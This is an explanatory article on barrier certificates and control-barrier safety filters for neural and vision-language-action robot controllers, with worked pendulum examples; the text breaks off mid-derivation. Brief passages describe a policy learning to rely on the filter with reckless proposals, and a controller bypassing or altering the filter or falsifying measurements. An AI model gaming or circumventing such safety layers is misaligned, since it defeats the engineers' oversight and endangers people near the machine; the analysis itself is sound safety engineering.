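# Whether barrier-certificate safety proofs carry over to AI-controlled physical systems

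## What does a barrier certificate prove?

A barrier certificate is a mathematical function used to prove that a moving system never enters a forbidden region. The proof applies to a model, the equations that describe how the system moves, and covers all future time from every starting point in a stated set. Control engineers use these certificates, and the related control barrier functions, on cars, drones, walking robots and teams of robots. They are attractive for AI because a certificate rules out a whole class of outcomes at once, while nobody can inspect a neural network that steers a truck and say what it will do in every situation. However, the proof holds only for the equations, which may not account for the truck's lagging brakes, a camera that misjudges distance or a load that nobody weighed.

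The *plant* is the physical system being controlled, such as a truck, a robot or a power grid. Its *state* is the set of numbers that determine how it will move next. For a car on a straight road, these are position and speed. Both are needed because a car ten metres from a wall may be parked or may be doing 100 km/h. A *differential equation* gives the rate at which each of these numbers changes, depending on the state and on the command to the motors or brakes. The *controller* is the rule that turns the state into a command. An engineer may write that rule by hand. If training produces it, usually in the form of a neural network, it is called a *learned policy*. Once the controller is fixed, the starting state determines all later motion if the functions are reasonably smooth, because the state determines the command and the two together determine how the state changes.

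Engineers specify which states are acceptable with a function h that is positive inside the acceptable region, zero on its boundary and negative outside it. The *safe set* is all states x where h(x) ≥ 0. *Control Barrier Functions* (Ames, Coogan and colleagues, 2019) uses h = D − τv for a car following another car, where D is the distance to the car ahead, v is the follower's speed and τ is the smallest acceptable time gap. If τ is two seconds, a car travelling at 20 m/s must stay at least 40 metres behind. A set is *forward invariant* if a system that starts in it never leaves it. In this literature, a system is "safe" if its safe set is forward invariant, even if the system never does its intended task.

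### Why the function cannot cross zero

The standard conditions come from Prajna and Jadbabaie (2004), in *Safety Verification of Hybrid Systems Using Barrier Certificates*. Their function B has the opposite sign from h: it is positive where things are bad, so B = −h translates between the two. The conditions are:

- B(x) ≤ 0 at every state where the system may start.
- B(x) > 0 at every unsafe state.
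- dB/dt ≤ 0 along the model's motion, at every state and for every disturbance in a stated range. (A disturbance is an influence that the model leaves out, such as a gust of wind, and treats as an unknown signal.)

Suppose a trajectory ran from a permitted starting state to an unsafe state. B would be zero or less at the start and above zero at the end, so it would have to rise somewhere along the way. B never rises, so no such trajectory exists. This argument holds however long the system runs, and it doesn't require solving the differential equation, which nobody can do for most interesting systems.

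Prajna's *Optimization-Based Methods for Nonlinear and Hybrid Systems Verification* (2005) gives an example where it matters that the proof has no time limit. The system has two state variables, with dx₁/dt = x₂ and dx₂/dt = −x₁ + x₁³/3 − x₂. It may start anywhere in a disc of radius 0.5 around (1.5, 0), and the unsafe region is a disc of radius 0.4 around (−1, −1). The starting disc contains an unstable equilibrium, and a trajectory can stay near it for an arbitrarily long time before moving away. Computing trajectories over any finite period therefore cannot determine exactly whether the system can reach the unsafe region. A degree-four polynomial B proves that it cannot. B is about −3.2 at the centre of the starting disc and about 7.8 at the centre of the unsafe one, and −dB/dt is a sum of squares of polynomials, so B never increases along a trajectory.

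The third condition looks stronger than it needs to be. To keep B from becoming positive, it should be enough to stop it at zero, and Prajna and Jadbabaie also offered a version that requires dB/dt ≤ 0 only where B = 0. But a system can satisfy that version and still become unsafe. Prajna gives a counterexample with a single variable x, where dx/dt = 1, x starts at or below −1, every x ≥ 1 is unsafe, and B = x³. B is zero only at x = 0, where dB/dt = 3x² = 0, so the condition holds, yet x passes through zero and reaches the unsafe region. One repair is to require dB/dt to be strictly negative wherever B = 0, and another is to require that B have a non-zero slope there and that the dynamics be smooth enough. This boundary version is also the oldest form of the idea. Ames and colleagues trace it to the mathematician Nagumo, who showed in the 1940s that, if h has a non-zero slope at the edge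 of a set, the set is invariant exactly when h does not decrease anywhere on that edge.

### Leaving the command free

A barrier certificate judges a finished loop, controller included. If the controller is a network and someone retrains it, the old proof lapses. A *control barrier function* (CBF) avoids this by leaving the command open. The model now has the form

dx/dt = f(x) + g(x)u,

where u is the command, f is the drift (how the state moves when the command is zero) and g describes how the command pushes the state. The rate of change of h splits the same way:

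dh/dt = L_f h(x) + L_g h(x)·u.

The symbols L_f h and L_g h are standard names for two slopes: L_f h is the rate at which h changes under the drift alone, and L_g h is the leverage of the command, the amount that one unit of u adds to that rate. The function h is a CBF if at every state of interest there is some available command for which

dh/dt ≥ −α(h(x)).

Here α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0, and the simplest choice is a constant times h. Well inside the safe set, h is large and the inequality lets it fall quickly. The permitted rate of fall shrinks closer to the edge and is zero on the edge. If α(h) = 0.2h, with time in seconds, h can fall at a rate of at most a fifth of its current value per second, so after ten seconds it is still at least 13.5% of what it was, and it never reaches zero in finite time. In *Characterizing Safety*, Konda, Ames and Coogan base their proof on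 comparing h with a one-variable system that cannot go negative. If h always changes at least as favourably as that system, h cannot go negative either. Their proof does not need the condition on the slope because the inequality holds across the whole domain, not just on the edge.

Earlier definitions of a CBF required dh/dt ≥ 0 everywhere. That also keeps the system safe, but it prevents the system from ever moving closer to the edge of the safe set. A car under such a rule could never narrow the gap to the car ahead, even from 200 metres. The term −α(h) removes this restriction.

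The inequality also helps outside the set. There h is negative and −α(h) is positive, so the inequality forces h to rise and the state moves back towards the set. Ames and colleagues stress that this matters in practice because noise and modelling errors may push a real system out of the set. *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems* (2016) also defines its function on a region larger than the safe set to allow for perturbations of the model. Moving back towards the set is still a much weaker guarantee than never leaving it. How far out the state can go depends on the size of the error, and this dependence is the subject of input-to-state safety.

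The central theorem, as Ames and colleagues state it, is that any sufficiently smooth controller whose commands satisfy the inequality keeps the safe set forward invariant, if h is a CBF whose slope does not vanish on the set's edge. The theorem places no condition on where the controller came from, so it applies equally to hand-written rules and learned policies, provided that the commands that reach the plant satisfy the inequality.

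### The safety filter

The simplest way to make them satisfy it is to correct them on the way. Choi, Tomlin and colleagues (2025), in *When are safety filters safe?*, describe a *safety filter* as a separate module, the final layer before the plant, which checks each command and overrides it as little as possible. Let k(x) be the command that the original controller proposes. The filter then solves a small optimisation problem at each instant:

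choose u to minimise ½‖u − k(x)‖², subject to L_f h(x) + L_g h(x)·u ≥ −α(h(x)).

This is a *quadratic program*, a problem with a squared quantity to minimise and constraints that are linear in the unknown. The linearity keeps the problem simple, however complicated f, g and h are as functions of the state. At any one instant they are just numbers, and the constraint divides the space of commands in two along a straight line or plane.

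With one constraint and no limits on the command, the program has an explicit solution, which Alan, Taylor and colleagues (2022), in *Control Barrier Functions and Input-to-State Safety with Application to Automated Vehicles*, write out. For a single command u it is

u = k(x) + max{0, η(x)}·L_g h(x),

η(x) = −[L_f h(x) + L_g h(x)·k(x) + α(h(x))] / (L_g h(x))².

The term in square brackets is the margin by which the proposed command meets the condition. If the margin is positive, η is negative, so the maximum is zero and the filter leaves the command unchanged. If the margin is negative, the filter adjusts the command in the direction that raises h, by just enough to bring the margin to zero.

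The formula divides by L_g h, and where L_g h = 0 the filter sets η to zero and does nothing. At such a state the command has no immediate effect on h, so the drift alone must satisfy the condition. This gives a test for whether a proposed h is a CBF. Alan and colleagues require L_f h(x) + α(h(x)) to be strictly positive wherever L_g h(x) = 0.

### A pendulum with numbers

Alan and colleagues try this out on an inverted pendulum, a rod that balances upright on a pivot with a motor supplying torque at the base. The state is the lean θ away from upright, in radians, and the angular velocity ω. The mass is 2 kg, the length 1 m, and gravity rounds to 10 m/s². The model is

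dθ/dt = ω, dω/dt = 10 sin θ + u/2.

Gravity tips the pendulum further the way it already leans, and the torque u, in newton-metres, has to counter it. For the safe set they take

h = 1 − θ²/a² − ω²/b² − θω/(ab), with a = 0.25 rad and b = 0.5 rad/s,

which comes to h = 1 − 16θ² − 4ω² − 8θω. The safe states form a tilted ellipse. They also take α(h) = 0.2h, the rate from the example above.

The tilt comes from the θω cross term. The product θω is positive when the pendulum is falling further from upright and negative when it is returning, so the cross term trims the set on the falling side and extends it on the returning side. At a lean of 0.2 rad, the pendulum may fall at up to 0.16 rad/s or return at up to 0.56 rad/s. Without the cross term, the limit would be 0.3 rad/s in both directions.

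Now the test. The leverage is L_g h = −4(θ + ω), which vanishes on the line ω = −θ. On this line the pendulum is always returning towards upright. Substituting ω = −θ gives L_f h = 24θ² and h = 1 − 12θ², so that

L_f h + 0.2h = 0.2 + 21.6θ²,

which is positive for every θ. The function passes. Where the motor has no leverage, the pendulum is already moving back at a speed that raises h on its own. On the edge of the ellipse this happens at a lean of about 0.29 rad, and there h is rising at 2 per second without any help.

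Without the cross term, the function is 1 − 16θ² − 4ω², and it fails. The leverage becomes −4ω, which is zero when the pendulum is momentarily at rest. The drift also contributes nothing at rest, because the angle is not changing and a small change in speed has no first-order effect on ω². The sum in the test therefore reduces to 0.2(1 − 16θ²). At a lean of 0.25 rad, right on the edge, this sum is zero and the constraint becomes 0 ≥ 0. Every torque satisfies it, so the filter will pass a command that pushes the pendulum outward. At 0.26 rad, the condition requires h to rise by at least 0.016 per second, but no torque can make h rise at that instant.

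The same resting state, θ = 0.25 and ω = 0, also lies on the edge of the tilted ellipse, but there the leverage is −1 and the condition requires a torque of at least 4.95 N·m towards upright. This minimum is the torque that holds a 2 kg pendulum of this length still against gravity at that angle.

A controller that produced exactly dω/dt = −4θ would carry the state around the edge of the untilted ellipse without ever crossing it, but the function leaves no margin from which to build a filter. In the terms of *Is Your Safe Controller Actually Safe?* (Kim, 2026), the function is a candidate CBF, which only describes a set of acceptable states, and not a valid one. Kim argues that robotics papers often ignore this difference, choosing h from the geometry of the obstacles and then citing the theorem as though h had been shown to be valid.

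To see the filter at work, Alan and colleagues add a hand-designed controller that cancels gravity and steers gently towards upright:

k = 2(−10 sin θ − 0.6θ − 0.6ω).

The pendulum starts at θ = −0.1 and ω = 0.5, where h = 0.24. Without the filter, this controller eventually brings the pendulum upright, but first the pendulum swings through the vertical and leaves the ellipse after about 0.4 seconds, reaching a lean of roughly 0.35 rad. With the filter, the state stays inside the ellipse.

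The filter changes a command only when the command would violate the condition. At the start the controller proposes 1.52 N·m, which is below the limit of 1.78, so the filter leaves it unchanged. Now suppose the pendulum is at θ = 0.1 and ω = 0.3. The value of h is again 0.24, but the pendulum has passed upright and is falling away from it. The controller proposes −2.48 N·m. The drift alone would lower h at 4.87 per second, and the leverage is −1.6, so the margin in the square bracket is −4.87 + 3.96 + 0.05, or about −0.86. Dividing the shortfall by 1.6² gives η ≈ 0.34, and the correction is 0.34 × (−1.6) = −0.54. The filter therefore sends −3.02 N·m. Under that command h falls at 0.048 per second, a fifth of its current value and the fastest fall the condition permits.

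### What the proof takes for granted

Everything above is a theorem about two equations. Applying it to a real pendulum or truck requires further premises. We assume throughout that the certificate is valid for its model, though checking this is a separate task. Panja and Platzer (2026) develop a formal logic for that task in *Comparison Invariants for Verifying Control Invariance* and remark that unverified candidates are common. A valid certificate carries over to the physical system only if the following six claims about the world are true, and the proof establishes none of them.

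1. **The dynamics are right.** The functions f and g have to describe how the plant really moves. If the pendulum weighs 2.5 kg and not 2, holding it at the edge takes 6.19 N·m, and the 4.95 that the condition accepts will let it fall. The conditions of Prajna and Jadbabaie do cover disturbances, but only those in a range that somebody wrote down beforehand, so for them the premise becomes that the range is wide enough.

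2. **The controller and the filter receive the true state.** Both compute with θ and ω as if these were known exactly. On a machine the numbers come from state estimation, which infers them from sensors. If the pendulum is at rest at 0.25 rad and the estimate is 0.20, the filter works with h = 0.36 when the true value is zero.

3. **The actuator applies the command at once and as given.** The theorem lets the command change at every instant and has it act immediately. Alan and colleagues list the ways in which the input that a system receives can differ from the one the controller sent: slow actuators, delays, rounding, saturation and noise.

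4. **A safe command exists within the actuator's limits.** The explicit formula for the filter contains no limits. A motor that can deliver only 4 N·m cannot supply the 4.95 that the pendulum needs at the edge. Kim gives a starker case, a vehicle that must not pass a wall and can brake at no more than some maximum rate. To stop from speed v it needs a distance of v² divided by twice that rate. A vehicle that touches the wall while still moving towards it is at an acceptable position, and no command can save it. The safe set has to leave such states out, for instance by keeping only those from which a backup controller could still recover.

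5. **The system starts inside the set.** Forward invariance is a promise about trajectories that begin in the safe set. If someone switches the filter on while the truck is already too close to the car in front, the condition will drive the truck back towards a safe distance, and the collision may come first.

6. **The set captures the harm that matters.** A person chose h, and the theorem protects whatever that person wrote down. A rule about the distance to the car in front does nothing for the car behind. The filter can even do damage of its own: Choi and colleagues construct systems in which it keeps h ≥ 0 for ever while other parts of the state grow without bound, which would not have happened had there been no filter.

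## Does the guarantee hold when the controller is a learned policy?

There are two ways to prove safety for a system controlled by a neural network. In *closed-loop verification*, the certificate covers the network and the plant together. In *wrapping*, the network is not analysed; a filter or switch sits between it and the plant, and the proof covers only that layer. Closed-loop verification establishes more about the policy, but so far it works only for networks much smaller than those that drive general-purpose robots, and it must be repeated after every retraining. Wrapping avoids both problems but has other drawbacks.

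### Proving the network and the plant together

After training, a learned policy is a function N that turns the state x into a command N(x). Substituting this into the model gives dx/dt = f(x) + g(x)N(x), which has no free command, so the conditions of Prajna and Jadbabaie apply as they would to any other system. The hard part is finding a barrier certificate B and then checking that an inequality containing a neural network holds at infinitely many states.

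In *Learning Safe Neural Network Controllers with Barrier Certificates*, Zhao, Zeng and colleagues (2020) trained two networks at once, one for the controller and one for B. They sampled states on a grid, penalized each state that broke one of the three conditions, and adjusted both networks until the total penalty was zero. For the third condition, they used the strict boundary version, dB/dt < 0 wherever B = 0. Since samples rarely fall exactly on B = 0, they applied this penalty in a thin band around it.

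A penalty of zero does not prove that the three conditions hold at states between the samples. Zhao and colleagues therefore pass both networks to a solver that handles whole intervals of states and searches for any state that breaks one of the conditions. If the solver shows that no such state exists, B is a valid certificate.

The main example shows why this second step matters. A car moves at constant speed along a straight line, and the state is its distance from the line and its heading error. The car starts within 1 unit of the line and must stay within 5. The first pair of networks reached zero penalty on a grid of 65,536 points but failed the formal check. The networks passed after being retrained to make B fall at a rate of at least 0.01 in the band. The car still settled well away from the line. This was safe because the certificate only guaranteed the 5-unit limit, but decent steering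 required adding terms to the penalty.

All their controllers have a single hidden layer of five neurons, and the car's controller has 21 adjustable numbers. The formal check took 5 to 15 seconds for each of three systems with two state variables. It took 22 minutes for a bicycle with three state variables and 101 minutes for another three-variable system.

Later work has extended these limits only a little. *Set-Based Training of Neural Barrier Certificates for Safety Verification of Dynamical Systems* (2026) builds the check into training, so the certificate is valid once training converges. The barrier networks in its design comparison have five to ten neurons. *Training with Hard Constraints* (2026) covers systems with random disturbances and trains controllers together with certificates for four of them, but its certificate training still goes no higher than five state variables.

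*Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation* (Vertovec, Mathiesen and colleagues, 2025) verifies the largest networks, but they are barrier functions, not controllers. The method divides the state space into triangles, or their higher-dimensional equivalent, and computes linear upper and lower bounds on the network and its slope over each piece. If the bounds show whether the barrier condition holds on a piece, that piece is finished. Otherwise, the method splits it along its longest edge and repeats the computation. A network with layers of 128, 256 and 128 neurons took 145 seconds to verify on an old desktop graphics card, while an earlier solver ran out of time on it. The hardest case had only two layers of 64 neurons but needed three million pieces and 36 minutes. None of the systems had more than four state variables.

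Retraining the policy removes the guarantee until an engineer rechecks the third condition. Only that condition involves the controller, through dB/dt, so the engineer can keep the old B and rerun that one check. It may well succeed if the new policy behaves much like the old one where B = 0.

*Vancomycert* (2026), a case study of a drug-delivery system, describes a neater method called VerSAILLE. Its users first prove that a range of commands is safe at each state, then turn that range into a specification for the network. Any network that meets the specification is guaranteed to keep the system safe for unlimited time. A retrained network must still be checked against the specification, but it doesn't need a new safety proof. The method is similar to a control barrier function, except that the check happens once, before deployment, and has to cover every state.

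### Why a filter does not need a good policy

The safety filter checks the constraint on dh/dt while the system runs, and only at the current state. The policy's proposal k(x) appears only in the quantity the filter minimises, not in the constraint, so the filter's command satisfies the constraint whatever the policy proposes. Beyond that, the invariance theorem requires only some smoothness from the policy.

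In the pendulum example, at θ = 0.1 and ω = 0.3, the filter changed the hand-designed controller's torque from −2.48 N·m to −3.02 N·m, the weakest torque that the condition allows. If a badly trained network output +50 N·m, pushing hard in the direction of the fall, the filter would replace that with the same −3.02 N·m. It would pass an output of −5 N·m unchanged, because that already satisfies the condition. Retraining the network changes its outputs but not the safety argument.

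One thing the argument needs from the rest of the system is a command that varies smoothly enough with the state for the differential equation to have a solution. When h passes the test for a CBF, the filter's formula adds no jumps, so the filtered command is continuous if the policy is. Ordinary networks are continuous functions, but some robot policies are not. *Your Model Already Knows* (2026) recounts that the RT series of robot models introduced action tokens. A policy that uses them chooses each action from a finite list, so its output has to jump somewhere. Isolated jumps in time don't break the argument, because h cannot jump and the inequality still holds on either side. The argument can fail if the command flips back and forth without limit along some line in the state space. Real controllers avoid this by holding each command for a fixed period, though that weakens the guarantee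 in a different way.

The filter also needs a correct model of the input channel, the function g. Suppose the pendulum's motor delivers only 80% of the commanded torque. The filter sends −3.02 N·m, the pendulum gets −2.41, and h falls at 1.01 per second when the condition permits only 0.048. The filter's calculation does not reveal the shortfall. The quality of the policy now matters again, because a policy that keeps the pendulum near upright will rarely expose the weak motor, while one that always pushes outward will expose it constantly. A policy can also steer the system to the states where the model is least accurate.

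Finally, every command has to pass through the filter. The theorem doesn't cover the system if the policy has a second path to the motors or can change the filter's settings. Preventing this depends on wiring and software permissions, not on any property of h.

### Switching to a backup controller

A filter adjusts individual commands, whereas the *Simplex architecture*, a design from the 1990s, replaces the whole controller when necessary. It has a high-performance controller with no safety proof, a simple backup controller with one, and a decision module that chooses which controls the plant. *A Barrier Certificate-based Simplex Architecture with Application to Microgrids* (Damare, Roy and colleagues, 2022) uses a barrier certificate both to prove the backup controller safe and to decide when to switch. A shorter version of the paper calls the design Bb-Simplex.

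The certificate h applies to the plant under the backup controller. This is closed-loop verification again, but of a controller simple enough to verify. It shows that the backup can keep the plant safe forever from any state with h > 0. The decision module only has to hand control to the backup before the neural controller takes the plant out of that region.

Time runs in control periods of length η, and the command stays constant within each period. When the network proposes a command u, the decision module predicts the value that h would have one period later, using a Taylor expansion:

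ĥ = h + h′η + h″η²/2 + … + h⁽ⁿ⁾ηⁿ/n!

Here h′, h″ and so on are the successive time derivatives of h if the plant moves under u. The chain rule gives them from the model. By Taylor's theorem, the error of this prediction is at most

λ = the largest value of |h⁽ⁿ⁺¹⁾|·ηⁿ⁺¹/(n+1)!

over all states within the plant's operating limits. The module switches to the backup if ĥ − λ ≤ 0, that is, if it cannot rule out that h will reach zero. Since λ is a valid bound only within the operating limits, the module also switches if the state could cross one of those limits in a single period. Earlier barrier-based versions computed the whole set of reachable states at every step, which is much more expensive than evaluating a polynomial. The neural controller gets control back once h is large compared with its rate of change, enough to last for m more periods at that rate.

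The condition does not depend on how u was chosen, so the guarantee holds for any proposal, just as with the filter. However, the published proof has a small gap. The quantity ĥ − λ is a lower bound on h at the end of the period, but the proof uses it as a lower bound throughout the period. If h dipped below zero and recovered within one period, the check would miss it. Such a dip would have to be very sharp, and checking the lowest value of the polynomial over the whole period, with the same λ, would close the gap.

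Damare and colleagues tested the design on a simulated microgrid, a small power network with solar panels, a battery and a diesel generator. The voltage at the solar inverter must stay within 3% of 480 volts to count as safe. The backup is a droop controller, a standard proportional rule in power engineering. The neural controller has four hidden layers of 128 neurons. It learned by reinforcement learning, or trial and error with numerical rewards, over a million simulated steps of 3.2 milliseconds each. It earned 100 points for a voltage close to the target and lost 1,000 for any command that would trigger the switch.

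The trained network brought the voltage to its target about 30% sooner than the droop controller, and the switch never triggered in those runs. To test whether the switch acts too early, a dummy controller that pushes the voltage up without stopping took the network's place. The switch triggered at 492.1 volts on average, about three control periods (9 milliseconds) before the dummy would have broken the 494.4-volt limit.

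An attack on the neural controller used the gradient of the network's own estimate of future reward to shift starting states towards ones where the chosen action is bad. From 100,000 starting states, it found 8, 6 and 5 harmful ones in three configurations of the grid. All of them led to a voltage violation when the network ran alone, and none did with the switch in place.

These 19 cases are a useful check of the implementation, but the general claim rests on the theorem and its premises. The certificate comes from an analytical model, while the simulator is more detailed and includes realistic transmission lines. Voltages in the two differed by at most 0.21%, which is small, but the switching condition makes no allowance for it. The attacks also started the plant in awkward states but did not falsify the measurements that the decision module uses. An attacker who could falsify them would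 undermine the proof itself, because it relies on those measurements.

While the backup is in control, the design also lets another module retrain the network on what just went wrong. When the backup kept control for long enough each time (m = 3 or 4), the retrained network could handle all the harmful states on its own, but with m = 2 it still failed on some. Under closed-loop verification, every such update would void the proof.

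### Filters on vision-language-action models

Wrapping matters most for policies that no one can realistically verify directly. A *vision-language-action model* takes camera images and a written instruction, such as "put the bowl on top of the cabinet", and outputs the motions of a robot arm. These models are built on pretrained vision-language models, often with billions of parameters.

Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *VLSA*, put a barrier filter called AEGIS behind one of them, π0.5. The software computes the filter's h from images. A vision-language model names the single most dangerous obstacle in the scene, an object detector locates it, and depth cameras turn it into a 3D point cloud. The software then fits the smallest ellipsoid around those points. A second ellipsoid encloses the robot's hand, and h is the distance between the two. The filter changes the arm's commanded velocity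 as little as possible while keeping dh/dt ≥ −10h. The hand may therefore approach at up to 0.5 m/s when it is 5 cm from the obstacle, and at up to 0.1 m/s when it is 1 cm away. The filter adds about a third of a millisecond to each step.

Their test, SafeLIBERO, consists of 1,600 simulated episodes in which everyday objects stand near the target or in the arm's path. With the arm free to move and rotate, the results were:

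| Task group | Episodes with a collision, π0.5 alone | With AEGIS | Task success, π0.5 alone | With AEGIS |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Spatial | 86.0% | 32.0% | 59.3% | 68.5% |
| Goal | 80.0% | 23.5% | 60.0% | 82.8% |
| Object | 82.0% | 28.7% | 57.5% | 72.5% |
| Long | 83.5% | 40.2% | 54.3% | 46.3% |
| Average | 82.9% | 31.1% | 57.8% | 67.5% |

This is a large improvement, but it falls far short of the paper's theorem, which guarantees that the hand will never touch the obstacle if the system has picked the right obstacle and the ellipsoid encloses all of it. Hu and colleagues trace the remaining collisions to failures of these assumptions: the wrong object, the wrong position, or an ellipsoid that is too small. The software discards the farthest 20% of the obstacle's points as probable noise before it fits the ellipsoid, so it is not surprising that some ellipsoids are too small.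 Other collisions involve the rest of the arm, which h leaves out. These explanations all concern the construction of h rather than π0.5, which fits the independence argument.

The two averages also don't show how often the robot completed the task without a collision. If 68.9% of episodes were collision-free and 67.5% were successful, anywhere from 36% to 67.5% could have been both. *SafeDojo* (2026) tested AEGIS separately and reports collision rates, success rates and a score called SSR, which is presumably the share of episodes that were both safe and successful. SSR ranges from 2% to 90% across 16 tasks, with a mean of about 30%.

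Several 2026 papers address these gaps. *Neuro-Symbolic Safety Guidance for Vision-Language-Action Models via Constrained Flow Matching* builds the constraint into action generation. Its tests take obstacle positions directly from the simulator, so they evaluate control without the task of locating obstacles, which caused AEGIS the most trouble. *VLPSA* extends protection to the robot's full body, and *Multi-Link Safety Filtering for VLA Policies Around Moving Hazards* covers several links of the arm and moving hazards.

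### When the filter stops the robot

A common complaint about safety filters is that they can leave a robot stuck. If the policy steers the hand straight at an obstacle, the smallest correction is to slow it down. The hand creeps towards the obstacle ever more slowly and never goes round it, because going round would change the command more than stopping would. The stuck robot still counts as safe because h stays positive.

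This is not the main effect in the SafeLIBERO results, where success went up in three of the four groups, mostly because the unfiltered arm kept knocking things over and failing the task. But in the Long group, where tasks have the most steps, success fell by 8 points and the average episode grew from 421 to 455 steps. Hu and colleagues describe a related problem that probably contributed. The filter pushes the arm into positions that were rare in the policy's training data, such as unusually high above the table, and from there the policy behaves erratically and doesn't return to familiar positions.

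How much a filter restricts the controller depends on the filter's design. *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function* (2025) compares designs on a real robot arm handling an open bag. With no filter, the arm always lifted the bag and spilled the contents. A filter that switches to a backup only at the last moment prevented more of the movement than one that corrects commands gradually, and the arm could lift and shift the bag only slightly. This is one task, but it suggests that the all-or-nothing switch of the Simplex design hinders manipulation in a way that didn't show up in the microgrid.

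The obvious response is to train the policy with the filter in the loop, so that the policy visits the states the filter pushes it into and can learn to finish the task from there. Hu and colleagues similarly call for training data that covers these states.

### A policy can learn to lean on the filter

Training with the filter in the loop creates a different risk. The policy can end up making reckless proposals that the filter corrects. For the pendulum at θ = 0.1 and ω = 0.3, every proposal above −3.02 N·m results in the same applied torque, the same motion and therefore the same reward, so training does not favor −2.48 over +50. Similarly, a driving policy could learn to accelerate toward the vehicle in front, with the filter applying the brakes.

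This does not affect the proof, because the theorem allows any proposal, but it means that a real machine spends much of its time at the edge of the safe set, where a weak motor or a bad position estimate does the most damage. If the filter fails or someone switches it off, the policy may be worse than one that never had a filter. This is a deduction from the formula, and the size of the effect in practice has to be measured.

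The remedy is to penalize interventions during training. The microgrid controller lost 1,000 points for each command that would have triggered the switch, and it never triggered the switch in ordinary runs. *Discriminative Barrier Functions for Safe Adversarial Imitation Learning from Observation* (Vishwakarma, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) describes a method called CBF-RL that goes further. It puts a hand-written barrier condition into the training objective, so that the policy learns to respect the condition and can run without any filter. This avoids dependence on the filter but gives up the guarantee, because the trained policy will satisfy the condition most of the time, not always. It seems better to use the penalty in training and keep the filter in operation.

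### Harms that h leaves out

None of this helps with a harm that h doesn't describe. AEGIS protects one obstacle from the robot's hand. The policy also commands the gripper to open or close, but the filter's model of motion doesn't include that command. The arm can therefore drop a full glass on the floor and still satisfy the constraint, as long as the hand stays a safe distance from the obstacle.

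One response is to let people state the constraint in words. In *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (2026), a learned critic takes the camera image, a written constraint and the proposed action, and estimates whether the action would violate the constraint. If it predicts a violation, a second policy trained for safety takes over. This could cover spills and dropped glasses, which are very hard to write as a formula over positions and speeds.

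The drawback is that the critic is now a neural network. The filter's theorem applies only if h is a valid CBF, and the verification methods above can handle four or five state variables, not camera images. Learned barriers often go unverified even for simpler inputs. *Transferable Neural CBFs via Generalized Closure* (2026) points out that in several projects that reuse a learned barrier across robots or settings, the evidence that it still works is experimental. A filter with a learned critic may well prevent more harm than one with a proven h that covers a single obstacle, but there is no proof that it is safe.

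## What remains of the proof when the plant differs from its model by a bounded amount?

A safety filter computes its corrections from f and g, and no pair of equations describes a real machine exactly. Control engineers usually allow for this by adding an unknown signal d to the command:

dx/dt = f(x) + g(x)(u + d).

The controller sends u and the plant receives u + d. The error d can include the effects of sluggish brakes, friction in a motor, or a gust that pushes on the same joint as the motor. Its value at any moment is unknown, but someone must supply an error bound δ that the size of d never exceeds.

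There are two ways to repair the proof once δ is known. A *robust* barrier function keeps the original safe set and makes the filter conservative enough to withstand the worst possible d at every instant. *Input-to-state safety* allows the state to leave the set but proves a bound on how far.

Without some repair, a valid certificate may tolerate almost no difference between the plant and its model. Kolathaya and Ames (2018), in *Input-to-State Safety With Control Barrier Functions*, give the example dx/dt = −x + x²u, where every x up to 2 is safe and the barrier function is h = 2 − x. The command u = 0 is safe because x then decays towards zero. But if x starts at 2 and a constant disturbance d = 1 acts on the input, the initial rate of change is −2 + 4 = 2. The x² term then makes x grow faster and faster, and it reaches infinity after about 0.69 units of time.

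### Guarding against the worst disturbance

*Synthesis and Deployment of Maximal Robust Control Barrier Functions* (Nguyen et al., 2026) gives the general definition. A function h is a robust CBF if, at every safe state, some available command keeps dh/dt ≥ −α(h) for all disturbances in the permitted range. This is like a game in which the controller moves first and an opponent then picks the most harmful disturbance.

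When the disturbance enters through a single command, the most harmful reply is easy to find. It has size δ and pushes in whichever direction lowers h, which costs |L_g h|·δ. The filter's constraint therefore becomes

L_f h(x) + L_g h(x)·u − |L_g h(x)|·δ ≥ −α(h(x)).

The rest of the proof goes through as before, and h never drops below zero.

Suppose an unknown torque of up to 0.75 N·m acts on the pendulum at θ = 0.1 and ω = 0.3. The ordinary filter applies −3.02 N·m, while the robust one applies −3.77 N·m, exactly 0.75 N·m more in the safe direction. The drawback is that the robust filter adds this extra torque whenever it is active, even when there is no disturbance and the torque is unnecessary, because it cannot detect whether a disturbance is present.

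Oh and colleagues divide the literature into methods that subtract a general allowance from the constraint and methods that work out the worst disturbance at each state. An allowance is simpler to compute, but it may exceed the disturbance's largest possible effect, which makes the certified set smaller than necessary. *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Robust Control Barrier Functions* (2021) lets the range of disturbances vary with the state, so a designer doesn't have to assume the largest range everywhere.

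For a given range of disturbances, there is also a largest set of states that a controller could keep safe. Oh and colleagues approximate this set by training a controller and an adversary against each other. They test the method on the same pendulum with a torque limit of 20 N·m and a sideways force of up to 2 N, counting a lean of more than 60 degrees as failure. The learned safe set nearly fills the largest possible one, while a hand-derived robust barrier covers much less. They also simulate a four-legged robot with 36 state variables while a trained adversary pushes it with up to 50 N. The robot stayed safe in all 50 trials with the learned filter, in 38% with a filter that switches to a backup at the last moment, and in 16% with no filter.

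These results are strong, but the theorem applies to the exact solution of the game, and the robot uses a neural approximation. The adversary is also a neural network, and training may not have found the worst possible opponent.

### Letting the safe set grow

The second repair goes back to *Robustness of Control Barrier Functions for Safety Critical Control* (2016), which gave conditions under which a relaxed version of the safe set stays invariant despite disturbances. Kolathaya and Ames turned the idea into a way of designing controllers. They point out that engineers already added buffers to their safety margins to cover sensing errors and delays, but had no method for calculating their size.

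The method adds one term to the filter's constraint. From here on, α(h) is just a positive constant α times h. The new constraint is

L_f h + L_g h·u ≥ −αh + (L_g h)²/ε,

where ε is a positive number that the designer chooses. A smaller ε makes the filter more cautious. With several commands, the squared length ‖L_g h‖² takes the place of (L_g h)².

Now put the disturbance back in. The plant receives u + d, so h changes at the rate

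dh/dt = L_f h + L_g h·u + L_g h·d ≥ −αh + (L_g h)²/ε + L_g h·d.

The last two terms contain an unknown d multiplied by L_g h, which may be large. Completing the square separates them:

(L_g h)²/ε + L_g h·d = (L_g h/√ε + √ε·d/2)² − εd²/4.

A square is never negative and d² is at most δ², so the right-hand side is at least −εδ²/4. Therefore

dh/dt ≥ −αh − εδ²/4 = −α·(h + εδ²/(4α)).

Write H for the bracket, h + εδ²/(4α). It differs from h only by a constant, so it changes at the same rate, and dH/dt ≥ −αH. This is the ordinary barrier condition for H. If H starts at zero or above, it stays there, which means that

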